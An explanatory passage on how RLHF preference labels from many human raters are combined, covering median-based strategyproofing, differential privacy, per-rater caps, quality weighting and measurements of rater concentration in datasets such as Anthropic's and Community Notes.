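Kleine Buening and colleagues discourage exaggeration by making a separate estimate for each rater and taking the median. For example, suppose a reward model has one feature and five raters' labels imply weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. The mean is 0.6. The rater at 0.9 wants a higher value and can raise the mean to exactly 0.9 by answering as if their weight were 2.4. The same exaggeration would leave the median at 0.5. That rater could change the median only by reporting a weight below 0.5, which would move it further from 0.9.

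The full method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, must handle many features and uncertainty about each rater's weights. A rater's maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes that rater's labels most probable.

1. Fit a separate linear reward model to each rater's labels.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the rater's labels do not rule out.
3. For every combination of weights within these ranges, take the median for each feature.
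4. Choose the policy, or way of responding, that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The theorem limits how much a rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. With n labels per rater and d features, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the gain is with high probability at most of the order of

κ√(d/n).

The factor κ is large when the rater's comparisons provide little information about some of the policies the method might choose. Guarantees for RLHF usually depend only on how well the data covers the best policy. Here the data has to cover all the candidate policies, because a lie could lead the method to any of them.

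The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- Each rater's reward is linear in features that the developer knows.
- Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. A dishonest rater picks a false set of weights and answers as someone with those weights would.
- Each rater labels the same number of comparisons, which the developer fixes in advance. The paper notes that unequal numbers would complicate the statement but not prevent it.
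- The average feature values that the possible policies can achieve form a box, so a policy can raise or lower any feature without affecting the rest.

Without the last assumption, the method would be subject to the paper's own negative result, that a perfectly strategyproof method can do very badly for the raters as a group. The proof turns the choice of a policy into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Under that theorem, a voting rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

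The box avoids this problem because it lets the raters settle each feature separately. The best policy pushes a feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature, so apart from errors in estimating the weights, no rater gains by lying. In real responses, features can seldom be set separately. Shortening an answer usually removes detail, so a rater who cares about both has to trade one against the other.

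The protection also has a downside for honest raters. With s raters, the gap between the resulting policy and the best one is at most on the order of √(d/s) + κ*·s·√(d/n), where κ* measures how well the data covers the best policy. The first term arises because the method uses a median, while average welfare depends on the mean. The argument relies on the two being close, which may not hold if a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. The second term comes from estimating each rater's weights separately. If ten raters had identical tastes, the first term would disappear, but the remaining bound would still be about 30 times as large as the usual one for a single model trained on all their labels, ignoring coverage and constants. These are worst-case bounds, and the method may do better in practice.

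The number of labels per rater is a more immediate obstacle. If satisfaction runs from 0 to 1, and ignoring κ and constants, the limit on gains from lying is informative only when each rater supplies more labels than there are features. The last layer of a language model has thousands of features, but many raters supply only a few dozen labels. The median therefore seems better suited to a reward built from a handful of features, such as length and politeness, than to a full reward model.

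### How much a rater can gain by misreporting

Differential privacy limits the gain from lying without any assumptions about features or tastes. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, showed that if each participant has little effect on an outcome, each has little incentive to lie about their preferences. The result holds for any utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much a person values it.

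The proof takes one line. Let u(o) be the utility, zero or more, that a rater gets from a trained model o. Suppose that training is ε-differentially private with δ = 0, and that neighbouring datasets differ in all the labels of one rater. Then no model is more than e^ε times as likely after the rater lies as after the rater is honest, so

E[u after lying] = Σ u(o) Pr[o after lying] ≤ e^ε Σ u(o) Pr[o after honesty] = e^ε E[u after honesty].

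Under a per-rater guarantee, a rater who coordinates false answers across all their comparisons can raise their expected utility by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 11% at ε = 0.1. For three colluding raters, the limit is e^(3ε), or about 35% at the same ε, so small groups also gain little. Under a per-label guarantee, e^ε limits only the gain from changing one answer.

The 2014 lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* express the same idea as a difference. If utility lies between 0 and 1, a method is approximately truthful when no participant can gain more than a small fixed amount by misreporting. In this range, the factor e^ε limits the gain to 1 − e^(−ε), which is 0.095 at ε = 0.1 and 0.63 at ε = 1. At ε = 10 the limit is 0.99995, almost the largest gain possible.

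That is a problem because ε values up to 10 are common in academic papers and commercial products, according to Ponomareva and colleagues. They class an ε of 1 or less as strong protection and up to 10 as reasonable. Values in the second range may still be useful for privacy, especially if the developer also tests the model against realistic attacks, but they guarantee almost no limit on how much a rater can gain by lying.

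The limit also depends on how the guarantee defines neighbouring datasets. A rater who lies replaces one set of labels with another. If the guarantee covers only adding or removing a person, the replacement counts as a removal followed by an addition, and the limit rises from a factor of e^ε to e^(2ε), which at ε = 1 is 7.4 instead of 2.7. A δ above zero also raises the limit slightly.

Even a strict guarantee gives raters little reason to be careful. It limits what they can gain from honest labels as well as dishonest ones, so a rater who clicks at random to save time loses very little through the effect on the model. Bounding each rater can therefore discourage manipulation, but the developer needs some other way to encourage effort.

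### Knowing which labels come from the same person

All these methods require the developer to know who supplied each label. Amin and colleagues see this as a conflict between differential privacy and data minimisation, the principle of collecting and keeping as little personal data as possible. The developer must attach a stable identifier to each record, such as an email address, a device number or a code derived from one. They could delete these identifiers if they didn't need a cap, but in the extreme case they may have to keep them for as long as they keep the data.

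A developer can enforce a simple cap without recording who supplied each label. If the limit is 50, the developer can keep a count for each rater and refuse the 51st label. Training by example-level sampling requires only that no rater supplied more than 50. However, this method keeps each rater's first 50 labels, which may differ from a random 50. Without identifiers, the developer also cannot later lower the cap or delete one person's labels on request.

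McMahan and colleagues designed their method for federated learning, in which the examples stay on each person's device. The device computes the combined update from them, so the developer doesn't have to collect anyone's judgements. But phones have limited computing power, and Ponomareva and colleagues report that current systems can reliably train only models with fewer than 100 million parameters this way.

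Identifiers also don't correspond exactly to people. Amin and colleagues give the example of someone who opens a new private browser session before each visit to an embarrassing website. A system that treats each browser cookie as a person would split that person's data into many pieces and protect each one separately. People who frequently change identifiers tend to care most about privacy, and they would get the least protection.

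Ponomareva and colleagues accept that developers almost never know exactly who contributed what, but argue that the guarantee weakens gradually when this knowledge is imperfect. If a system protects each account at ε = 1 and someone has two accounts, that person's protection weakens to about ε = 2. Similarly, when five members of a family each mention a relative's illness, the guarantee still covers the illness, though less strongly. Developers can also test how much a model reveals about someone with, say, ten accounts, and should state where their unit of protection differs from a person.

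This is a better answer for privacy than for influence. A person with several accounts gets a separate cap for each. In the ten-rater example with a cap of 50, the heavy rater could spread 550 labels over 11 accounts, 50 on each. The cap would then remove none of them, and the heavy rater would again have 55% of the weight. Averaging by account, weighting accounts up to a ceiling, or taking the median across accounts would not help either, because this person would control 11 of the 20 accounts. The limit on the gain from lying would grow from e^ε to e^(11ε).

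The risk of one person posing as several raters depends on where the labels come from. A company that pays its annotators has to know whom it is paying, which makes the deception harder. Ordinary users can often open a new account in minutes, and those who want to manipulate the system have the strongest reason to do so. For public feedback, the strength of a per-rater bound therefore depends on the checks that stop one person from opening many accounts.

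### Records that belong to several people

Even with perfect identifiers, it can be unclear who owns a record. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email in which Alice wishes Bob a good recovery from surgery. If the system assigns the email only to its sender, it counts toward Alice's limit and not Bob's, even though it reveals Bob's surgery. Preference data can raise the same problem. When an annotator judges two answers to a patient's question, the record concerns both the annotator who made the choice and the patient who asked the question.

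Ganesh and colleagues therefore count everyone a record may concern as one of its owners. In their definition of privacy, two datasets are neighbours if each record has the same owners in both and only the contents of one person's records differ. The formal guarantee therefore covers the contents of every email Bob sent or received, but it doesn't hide the fact that he and Alice exchanged emails. A stronger definition would hide that too, but known methods for achieving it don't scale to training even modest models.

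User-level sampling no longer works in this setting. An email about Bob also enters Alice's average gradient, so clipping Bob's average doesn't limit the email's effect. Ganesh and colleagues instead choose records so that nobody appears in more than k of them, then clip each record's gradient.

Choosing the largest such set is easy when each record has one owner, because the developer can treat each person separately. When records have several owners, keeping one record can use up the allowance of people who appear in many others. The general problem is NP-hard, even when no record has more than three owners, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. If each record has at most two owners, such as a patient and an annotator, standard matching algorithms can find the largest set efficiently.

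For the general case they propose a greedy algorithm. It sorts the records by number of owners, fewest first, and goes through the list, keeping a record if none of its owners has reached the cap. Take five emails that belong to the following people:

1. Alice and Bob
2. Bob and Dan
3. Bob and Carol
4. Carol and Dan
5. Alice, Bob and Carol

With a cap of two, the algorithm keeps emails 1 and 2. Bob has now reached the cap, so the algorithm skips email 3, keeps email 4 and skips email 5. Three emails remain, and no other choice would have kept more.

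The researchers tested this on the abstracts of 1.9 million papers, assigning each abstract to everyone who wrote the paper. With a cap of three abstracts per person, the greedy algorithm kept 475,831 abstracts, 98.7% of the 482,128 in the largest possible selection. The difference hardly affected the trained model. The greedy algorithm has to process records one after another, but Ponomareva and colleagues describe a more recent method that works in parallel. In each round, people below the cap nominate records, and the method keeps a record only if all its owners nominated it.

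However, the greedy algorithm starts with the records that have the fewest owners, so the surviving records over-represent papers with few authors. In this dataset, abstracts with many authors were more useful for training. A model trained on the greedy selection did noticeably worse than one trained on a random selection of the same size with the same noise. The drop in performance was comparable to dividing ε by √2 or more. The random selection did not enforce the cap, so it does not provide the same guarantee.

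Ganesh and colleagues also tried letting the algorithm go through the list again and add second copies of records whose owners were still below the cap. The copies make the selection larger, so the same privacy guarantee needs less noise, but they also give more weight to people with few records and can bias the data. On the research abstracts, the copies improved the model at every privacy level tested, which suggests that reducing noise mattered more there than avoiding bias. In a synthetic classification task, they helped only when ε was below about 1 or 2.

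## The case for weighting raters by quality instead of capping them

A contribution cap considers how many labels a rater supplied but not how good they are. Yet a heavy rater may be the most practised person in the dataset, and this may be true of the prolific crowdworkers who supplied much of Anthropic's early preference data. Suppose that in the ten-rater example one response in each comparison really is better, and that the heavy rater picks it 90% of the time while the other nine pick it 60% of the time. Without a cap, 76.5% of the 1,000 labels are right on average. A cap of 50 discards 500 of the heavy rater's labels and none of the others', so the average falls to 63%.

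Some researchers therefore ignore volume and estimate how reliable each rater is. Labels from reliable raters then count for more, however many there are.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to measure people's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. They had errors in patient records in mind, but the method works for any question that several people answer. For preference labels, it goes as follows:

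1. Guess the better response in each comparison, for example by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by checking their choices against these guesses.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each response is to be the better one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each guess in proportion to its probability, until the estimates settle.

For example, Ana, Ben and Carl label the same 1,000 comparisons. Ana is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, but the developer doesn't know this. On average, all three agree on 340 comparisons, Ana disagrees with both of the others on 180, and Ben and Carl each disagree with both of the others on 240. Majority voting gets 79% of the comparisons right.

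In step 3, a rater with accuracy a multiplies the odds of the response they chose by a/(1 − a). If both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, and Ana disagrees with Ben and Carl, the odds that Ana is right are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4,

or a probability of 80%. Ana therefore outweighs the other two. The table shows how the method gets there from majority voting, assuming that each rater makes mistakes equally often in both directions.

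| Round | Ana's estimated accuracy | Ben's and Carl's estimated accuracy | Probability that Ana is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

The final answers always follow Ana, so 90% of them are right. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes six rounds just to reverse the majority's verdict. It works because a rater who is usually right agrees with other raters more often than two near-guessers agree with each other. Ana agrees with each of the others on 58% of comparisons, while Ben and Carl agree with each other on only 52%.

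This reasoning requires the raters to make their mistakes independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the model's key assumption. If one person answered through both Ben's and Carl's accounts, the accounts would always agree, and the method would estimate that both were perfect. Like a cap, the method is vulnerable to people with several accounts.

### Weighting raters in preference learning

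*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied a related method to preference learning. The method gives each rater a weight based on how closely each pair of raters' choices vary together. It then labels each comparison with the choice whose raters have the greater total weight.

They tested the method on simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters, most with error rates between 15% and 40%, who compared the movements of a simulated walking robot. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority voting in about 90% of crowds. The improvement was usually less than four percentage points, but larger when raters differed more in accuracy. In a crowd where weighting reduced errors by about four points, robots trained on the weighted labels performed better in all three tasks.

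The weights can also reveal a minority. In another simulation, 11 raters wanted a robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump. Early in training, the two groups had clearly different weights. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups no longer disagreed about its behaviour and the weights no longer distinguished them. However, every simulated rater answered every question, so no rater gave more labels than the others and the experiments could not show how weighting compares with a cap.

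In large preference datasets, many comparisons have only one label. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the language model itself as a second opinion. If the model gives probability p to the rater's choice, and the rater's estimated reliability is η, the probability that the label is right is

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)).

If the model gives the recorded choice a probability of only 20%, a label from a rater with 90% reliability has a 69% chance of being right, while a label from a rater with 60% reliability has a 27% chance. The model then trains on the recorded choice with this chance as its weight, w, and on the opposite choice with weight 1 − w. Each rater's new reliability is the average w of their labels.

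Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human raters. An automated judge preferred an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to reference answers 44.4% of the time with the reliability estimates and 39.3% without them. But the method improved results by up to seven points on datasets without rater identities, where it treated all the labels as coming from one person. Much of the benefit may therefore come from identifying doubtful labels, which doesn't require knowing who gave them.

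*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the Dawid–Skene method to MultiPref and also improved most results. The method classed 29% of comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every rater had equal weight. It dropped these ties from training, so weighting by quality can also discard data, in this case the contested comparisons. Neither study compared its weights with a contribution cap.

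Huang and colleagues also found that the raters with the lowest reliability scores were mostly people who had labelled very little, so their scores were unstable. This weakens the argument that weighting deals with the careless occasional raters whom a cap ignores, because a developer needs many labels from a person to know whether that person is careless.

### Checking whether raters agree with themselves

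Another way to judge quality is to check whether a rater answers similar questions consistently. This doesn't count people as unreliable merely because they disagree with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets this way. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 people's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful 150 prompts are.

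Ghafouri and colleagues first looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%). A robustness check with 43,933 PRISM pairs gave 54.9%, so the PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs they counted. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

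To compare raters, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in a random set of their ratings of the same size.

A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. A high ratio does not prove carelessness, because a careful rater should give different scores to a mild prompt and a severe one on the same theme, which also raises the ratio.

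In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this shift as more than 13 points, but that is the gap between the two halves.

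Li and colleagues then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether its score was above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure of 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 of 150), so it probably overstates the effect of removing only the inconsistent raters. They had also chosen mostly borderline prompts, whose verdicts change easily.

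Even so, a cap could not have produced these changes, because everyone in PluriHarms rated all 150 prompts and there was no difference in volume to correct. A developer also could not have screened out the inconsistent raters in advance, because demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked whether prolific raters dominated one of their results. They took 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater gave different scores to identical responses, and sorted them by likely cause. They averaged the score differences in two ways, weighting either each pair of scores or each rater equally.

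| Likely cause | Cases | Average difference, by pair | Average difference, by rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real opinion | 25 | 36.5 | 36.8 |
| Opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 33.1 | 33.5 |
| Confusion or inattention | 4 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| Real but unsettled opinion | 1 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| All cases | 44 | 34.96 | 33.17 |

The two averages differ by 1.8 points overall but by less than one point in every category, so prolific raters did not distort this result much. But the comparison covers only 44 cases, and it measures how much people contradict themselves, so it cannot show whether prolific raters change which responses a reward model prefers.

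Ghafouri and colleagues suggest multiplying each rater's part of the training loss by a reliability score, but leave open whether this would improve a reward model. To measure reliability, they recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats from each, so every rater would have to label roughly 190 to 400 items. In the ten-rater example, only the heavy rater labels that many.

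A rater can also be consistent but judge the wrong thing. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" may ignore whether an answer is kind or practical.

### When disagreement is not error

Weighting raters by agreement makes sense if each comparison has a right answer, but it is much harder to justify if people want different things. Li and colleagues treated disagreement about harm as information about people's values, and found that it varied with education, politics and experience of online abuse, among other traits. Those traits explained only a small part of the variation in ratings, so the finding doesn't rule out carelessness as another cause.

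Some methods go further than giving dissenters less weight. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, assign each rater a trust value α and model the probability that the rater prefers response A to response B as

σ(α(r(A) − r(B))).

When a rater's trust value α is negative, training treats the rater's choice as evidence for the opposite response, which is useful against a saboteur. In simulations, the method almost always identified which raters' choices to reverse, provided that reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. But the labels alone can't distinguish a saboteur from an honest minority with opposite tastes. The formula gives the same probabilities if every reward and every trust value changes sign, so the method relies on the majority to determine which side is right.

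Most of the labels may come from a minority of the raters. In the original ten-rater example, the heavy rater always prefers the long answer and the other nine always prefer the short one. Suppose a developer applies the formulas of Cao and colleagues, starting with 90% reliability for everyone and a model that gives each answer a 50% probability of being better. Because the heavy rater supplies 550 of the 1,000 labels, the first update raises the long answer's probability to 54%. The heavy rater's labels now look slightly more reliable and everyone else's slightly less, which pushes the probability up again. If the updates continue, the probability rises to 100% and the estimated reliability of the other nine falls to zero.

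A real language model would start with preferences from its earlier training, which could prevent this or make it worse. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could cause their method to treat incorrect labels as reliable.

With a cap of 50, the first update lowers the long answer's probability to 18%, and further updates take it to zero. The nine raters' preference then wins, but the heavy rater's disappears. The cap without reliability weights gave the long answer 10%, the share of raters who preferred it. Where people's tastes differ, agreement-based weights can make a majority preference look unanimous. Community Notes, the system that adds context to posts on X, partly avoids this by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree.

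### Combining weights with caps

Quality weights also have no natural upper limit. In the Dawid–Skene method, a label from a rater with 90% accuracy multiplies the odds of that answer by 9, and one from a rater with 99% accuracy multiplies them by 99. A rater whose only three labels all matched the final answers would have an estimated accuracy of 100%, and one of their labels could overrule any number of fallible raters. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) proposes a version that pulls each rater's estimated error rates toward a shared set of rates, which makes such extremes less likely.

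Other methods limit the weight of each label but not a rater's total. In the method of Cao and colleagues, the weight w never exceeds 1, but a rater with 550 labels weighted at 0.9 still has a total weight of 495. Hosseini and colleagues scale the trust values so that the largest is 1, which also leaves a rater's total unlimited.

Developers can limit the total by using weights and a cap together. If rater j has quality qⱼ between 0 and 1 and supplies nⱼ labels, the developer can set that rater's total weight to

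qⱼ × min(nⱼ, k),

where k is the cap. Suppose that the heavy rater's quality is 0.9 and the others' is 0.6. The heavy rater's share is then as follows:

| | Equal quality weights | Weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 55% | 65% |
| Cap of 200 | 31% | 40% |
| Cap of 50 | 10% | 14% |

Quality weighting alone increases the heavy rater's share, which is the intended result if that rater is better. The cap limits the damage if the quality estimate is wrong. The developer can still use all 550 labels to estimate quality, even if only 50 count in training.

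Combining quality weights with a cap on each rater does not automatically satisfy a per-rater privacy guarantee. If quality is measured by agreement between raters, changing one person's labels also changes other people's weights, so that person's influence can exceed the cap. A developer could avoid this by measuring quality separately, for instance with test questions whose answers are known, so that one rater's preference labels don't affect another rater's weight.

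## How concentrated feedback is, and whether heavy raters change the result

A cap on labels per rater changes nothing if everyone supplies the same number, and it only throws away useful data if heavy raters judge responses as everyone else does. The case for limiting heavy raters therefore needs evidence that some people supply far more labels than others, that they judge differently, and that their extra labels change the finished model. Published figures show that labels were heavily concentrated among a few raters in some early preference datasets and much less so in some newer ones. Most of the evidence on the other two points comes from Community Notes, where volunteers on X rate fact-checking notes rather than chatbot responses.

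### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the top-k share, the fraction of labels that come from the k most prolific raters. It doesn't show how evenly the labels were split among those k raters, or how many other raters there were.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, takes everyone into account. If rater i supplies xᵢ labels and there are n raters, it is

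G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ xᵢ).

It is 0 when everyone supplies the same number and approaches 1 when one person in a large group supplies them all.

The effective number of raters is

1 / Σᵢ sᵢ²,

where sᵢ is rater i's share of the labels. Ten equal raters have shares of 0.1 each, so the effective number is 1/(10 × 0.01) = 10. In the ten-rater example, it is 1/(0.55² + 9 × 0.05²), or 3.1.

| | No cap | Cap of 200 | Cap of 50 |
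|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the heaviest rater | 55% | 31% | 10% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Effective number of raters | 3.1 | 6.8 | 10 |

The squares come from the formula for the variance of a weighted average. Suppose half of a large population always prefers long answers, the other half always prefers short ones, and a developer hires ten of these people at random. If all ten supply the same number of labels, the share of labels for long answers will typically miss 50% by about 16 percentage points. If one of them supplies 55% of the labels, it will typically miss by about 29 points, the same as with three equal raters.

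Unlike the Gini coefficient, the effective number depends on the size of the group. With two heavy raters and 18 light ones in the same proportions, the effective number would double to 6.2, while the Gini coefficient would stay at 0.45. The effective number is therefore more useful to a developer who worries about a few people's tastes.

Calculating it exactly requires every rater's share, which papers seldom publish. A top-k share still gives an upper limit, because the sum of squares is smallest when the people within each group supply equal amounts. If the top k of n raters supply a share p of the labels, then

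effective number ≤ 1 / (p²/k + (1 − p)²/(n − k)).

By the same reasoning, the Gini coefficient is at least p − k/n.

### Early datasets from small workforces

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its first large preference dataset. The researchers recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and found that roughly 20 of them had supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers reviewed how sophisticated and varied these workers' conversations were, and used the results to choose a group of workers for the rest of the project.

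The concentration thus resulted partly from a hiring decision, and how workers were paid may also have contributed. Bai and colleagues also hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork, where it was easier to pay by the hour than by the task, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the total. They gave every comparison equal weight in training, so nothing offset the difference in volume.

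The released data contain 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, according to a table in Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. With 20 of the 115 supplying 80%, the effective number of raters is at most about 31, and lower if those 20 did not divide their work equally. If the 80% applies to the whole release, the 20 averaged about 6,800 comparisons each and the others about 360, but it may not apply exactly because the workforce changed during the project.

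These workers also wrote the prompts, so a person who supplied thousands of comparisons chose the topics for much of the dataset as well as judging which responses were better.

WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references, depended on even fewer people. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) report in *WebGPT* that 56 contractors supplied the data and that the top five provided around half. The effective number of contractors is therefore at most about 18, and could be as low as 5 if one person did nearly all of the top five's work. These figures cover about 6,200 demonstrations of how to research a question as well as 21,500 comparisons of answers, so the top five's share of the comparisons alone may have been different.

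OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, so the effective number of raters was at most about 40. It put a contribution cap on prompts instead of labels, taking no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. It also weighted every ranking equally. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons while a ranking of nine contains 36, but the loss averages over the comparisons in each ranking, so longer rankings don't count more.

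| | Raters | Known share | Gini coefficient | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | Top 20: about 80% | At least 0.63 | At most 31 |
| WebGPT, 2021 | 56 | Top 5: about 50% | At least 0.41 | At most 18 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 | – | – | At most 40 |

Recruiting many more people does not necessarily spread the work evenly. Over 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks for OpenAssistant, a project to build an open chatbot. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) found in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that a small number of power users still contributed a significant proportion of the dataset, and warned that this could bias it. The project encouraged heavy use by awarding points for completed tasks and publishing daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards.

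In OpenAssistant, several people ranked the replies to a prompt and a voting rule merged their rankings, so a heavy rater had only one vote among several on any set of replies. Someone who ranked a thousand sets still influenced more of the data than someone who ranked one.

### Newer datasets with more even workloads

Several recent datasets are large and well documented enough to check whether the early pattern continued. PRISM recruited 1,500 people to talk to 21 language models. Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues released in 2025, has 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In MultiPref, as described in *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses.

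| | Raters | Labels | Mean per rater | Median per rater | Labels linked to raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | Unknown | No |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 19 | Yes |
| MultiPref | 227 | 41,844 | 184 | – | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 67 | Yes |

In PRISM and Community Alignment, the mean is slightly below the median. A few very heavy raters would pull the mean well above the median, as in the ten-rater example, where the mean is 100 and the median is 50. Workloads therefore seem fairly even, although there could still be a few large contributors. We also can't tell from these figures whether the organisers limited how much each person could do.

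The work in MultiPref appears to be less evenly spread across raters. Huang and colleagues found that its least reliable raters had mostly labelled very little, so some raters must have labelled far fewer items than the average of 184.

PRISM and Community Alignment are research datasets built to study differences between people. For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts so that others could measure disagreement. A company that only wants a better chatbot has less reason to spread the work evenly among raters. The even workloads in these two datasets show that developers can avoid heavy raters, but they are weak evidence about commercial datasets.

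Feedback from ordinary users is probably distributed more like OpenAssistant's, because nobody assigns users a quota. Community Notes is the best-documented system of this kind, since X publishes every rating.

### Ratings on Community Notes

Volunteers write Community Notes on X, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system decides which notes to publish. In the pilot version, the note with the most helpful ratings appeared under the post. Volunteers tended to favour notes by people who shared their politics, so X switched to a bridging algorithm. It places raters on a spectrum of opinion by their past ratings, and publishes a note only if enough raters with opposing views find it helpful.

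*Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the ratings from January 2021 to December 2025. The figures here come from that preprint. A later version, *On the Vulnerability of Community Notes to Participation Concentration*, appears in the proceedings of ESORICS 2026, a computer security conference.

About 1.3 million people submitted 184 million ratings, an average of 142 each. Around 20% of the raters gave about 80% of the ratings, and the Gini coefficient was 0.78. The yearly coefficient rose from 0.69 in 2021 to 0.81 in 2023, then settled at 0.79. Nudo and colleagues conclude that ratings have become concentrated in a shrinking core of users, but the yearly figures show no increase after 2023.

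Note writing is also concentrated, though somewhat less so. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the top 10% of contributors wrote 58% of 1.8 million notes, with a Gini coefficient of 0.68.

A small share of raters supplies most of the ratings on Community Notes, much as 17% of annotators supplied about 80% of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset. But the effective number of raters could be as high as 400,000 on Community Notes, compared with 31 in Anthropic's dataset. With that many people, individual peculiarities would mostly cancel out if the heavy raters were a random selection of all raters, so the danger on Community Notes is that the heavy raters lean in one direction as a group.

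### How the most active raters differ

To study political leanings, Nudo and colleagues used the 10% of ratings that concerned posts by identifiable Democratic or Republican accounts. If a rater approved a note that called a post misleading, they counted this as a rating against the post's author. If the rater rejected the note, they counted it as a rating for the author. Each rater with at least 30 such ratings received a score,

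L = [(a_D − p_D) + (p_R − a_R)] / (a_D + p_D + a_R + p_R),

where a_D and p_D are the numbers of ratings against and for Democratic accounts, and a_R and p_R are the same for Republican accounts. Someone who approves 40 notes correcting Democrats and 10 correcting Republicans scores (40 − 10)/50 = 0.6, which counts as leaning Republican. Someone who approves 25 of each scores 0.

The median score across all these raters was −0.11, slightly on the Democratic side. Nudo and colleagues sorted the raters by activity into ten groups of equal size. In every group for which they give figures, the scores formed two clusters, one Democratic and one Republican. The gap between the clusters' centres was about 2.8 times their typical spread in the least active group and 4.2 times in the most active. The most active group leaned predominantly Republican, unlike raters overall.

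Some of the difference in polarization between more and less active raters may come from random error in the scores. A rater with no leaning who gives only 30 ratings will typically score about 0.18 away from zero by chance, while one who gives 3,000 will typically be within about 0.02. This extra spread makes the two clusters look less distinct among less active raters. But random error would not explain why the most active group leaned toward one party.

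The score also cannot separate bias from accuracy. If one party's accounts posted more misleading claims, a fair rater would approve more corrections of that party and appear to lean toward the other. Nudo and colleagues therefore describe the score as measuring raters' behaviour, not their beliefs.

Active raters also returned to the same accounts more often than chance would predict. According to Nudo and colleagues' fitted curve, someone with 1,000 ratings in the political sample had rated notes on posts by about 340 different accounts, compared with about 590 when the researchers shuffled the post authors at random. A cap on total ratings would only partly address this concentration, because a rater could still use all the permitted ratings on a few accounts.

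Heavy contributors may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to party. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* reports that the most active Community Notes user is tied to a cybersecurity company, Web3 Antivirus, which automatically publishes notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. Although this case concerns writing notes, not rating them, it shows that the heaviest contributor to a public system need not be an unusually keen member of the public, and may do specialised work that others would not.

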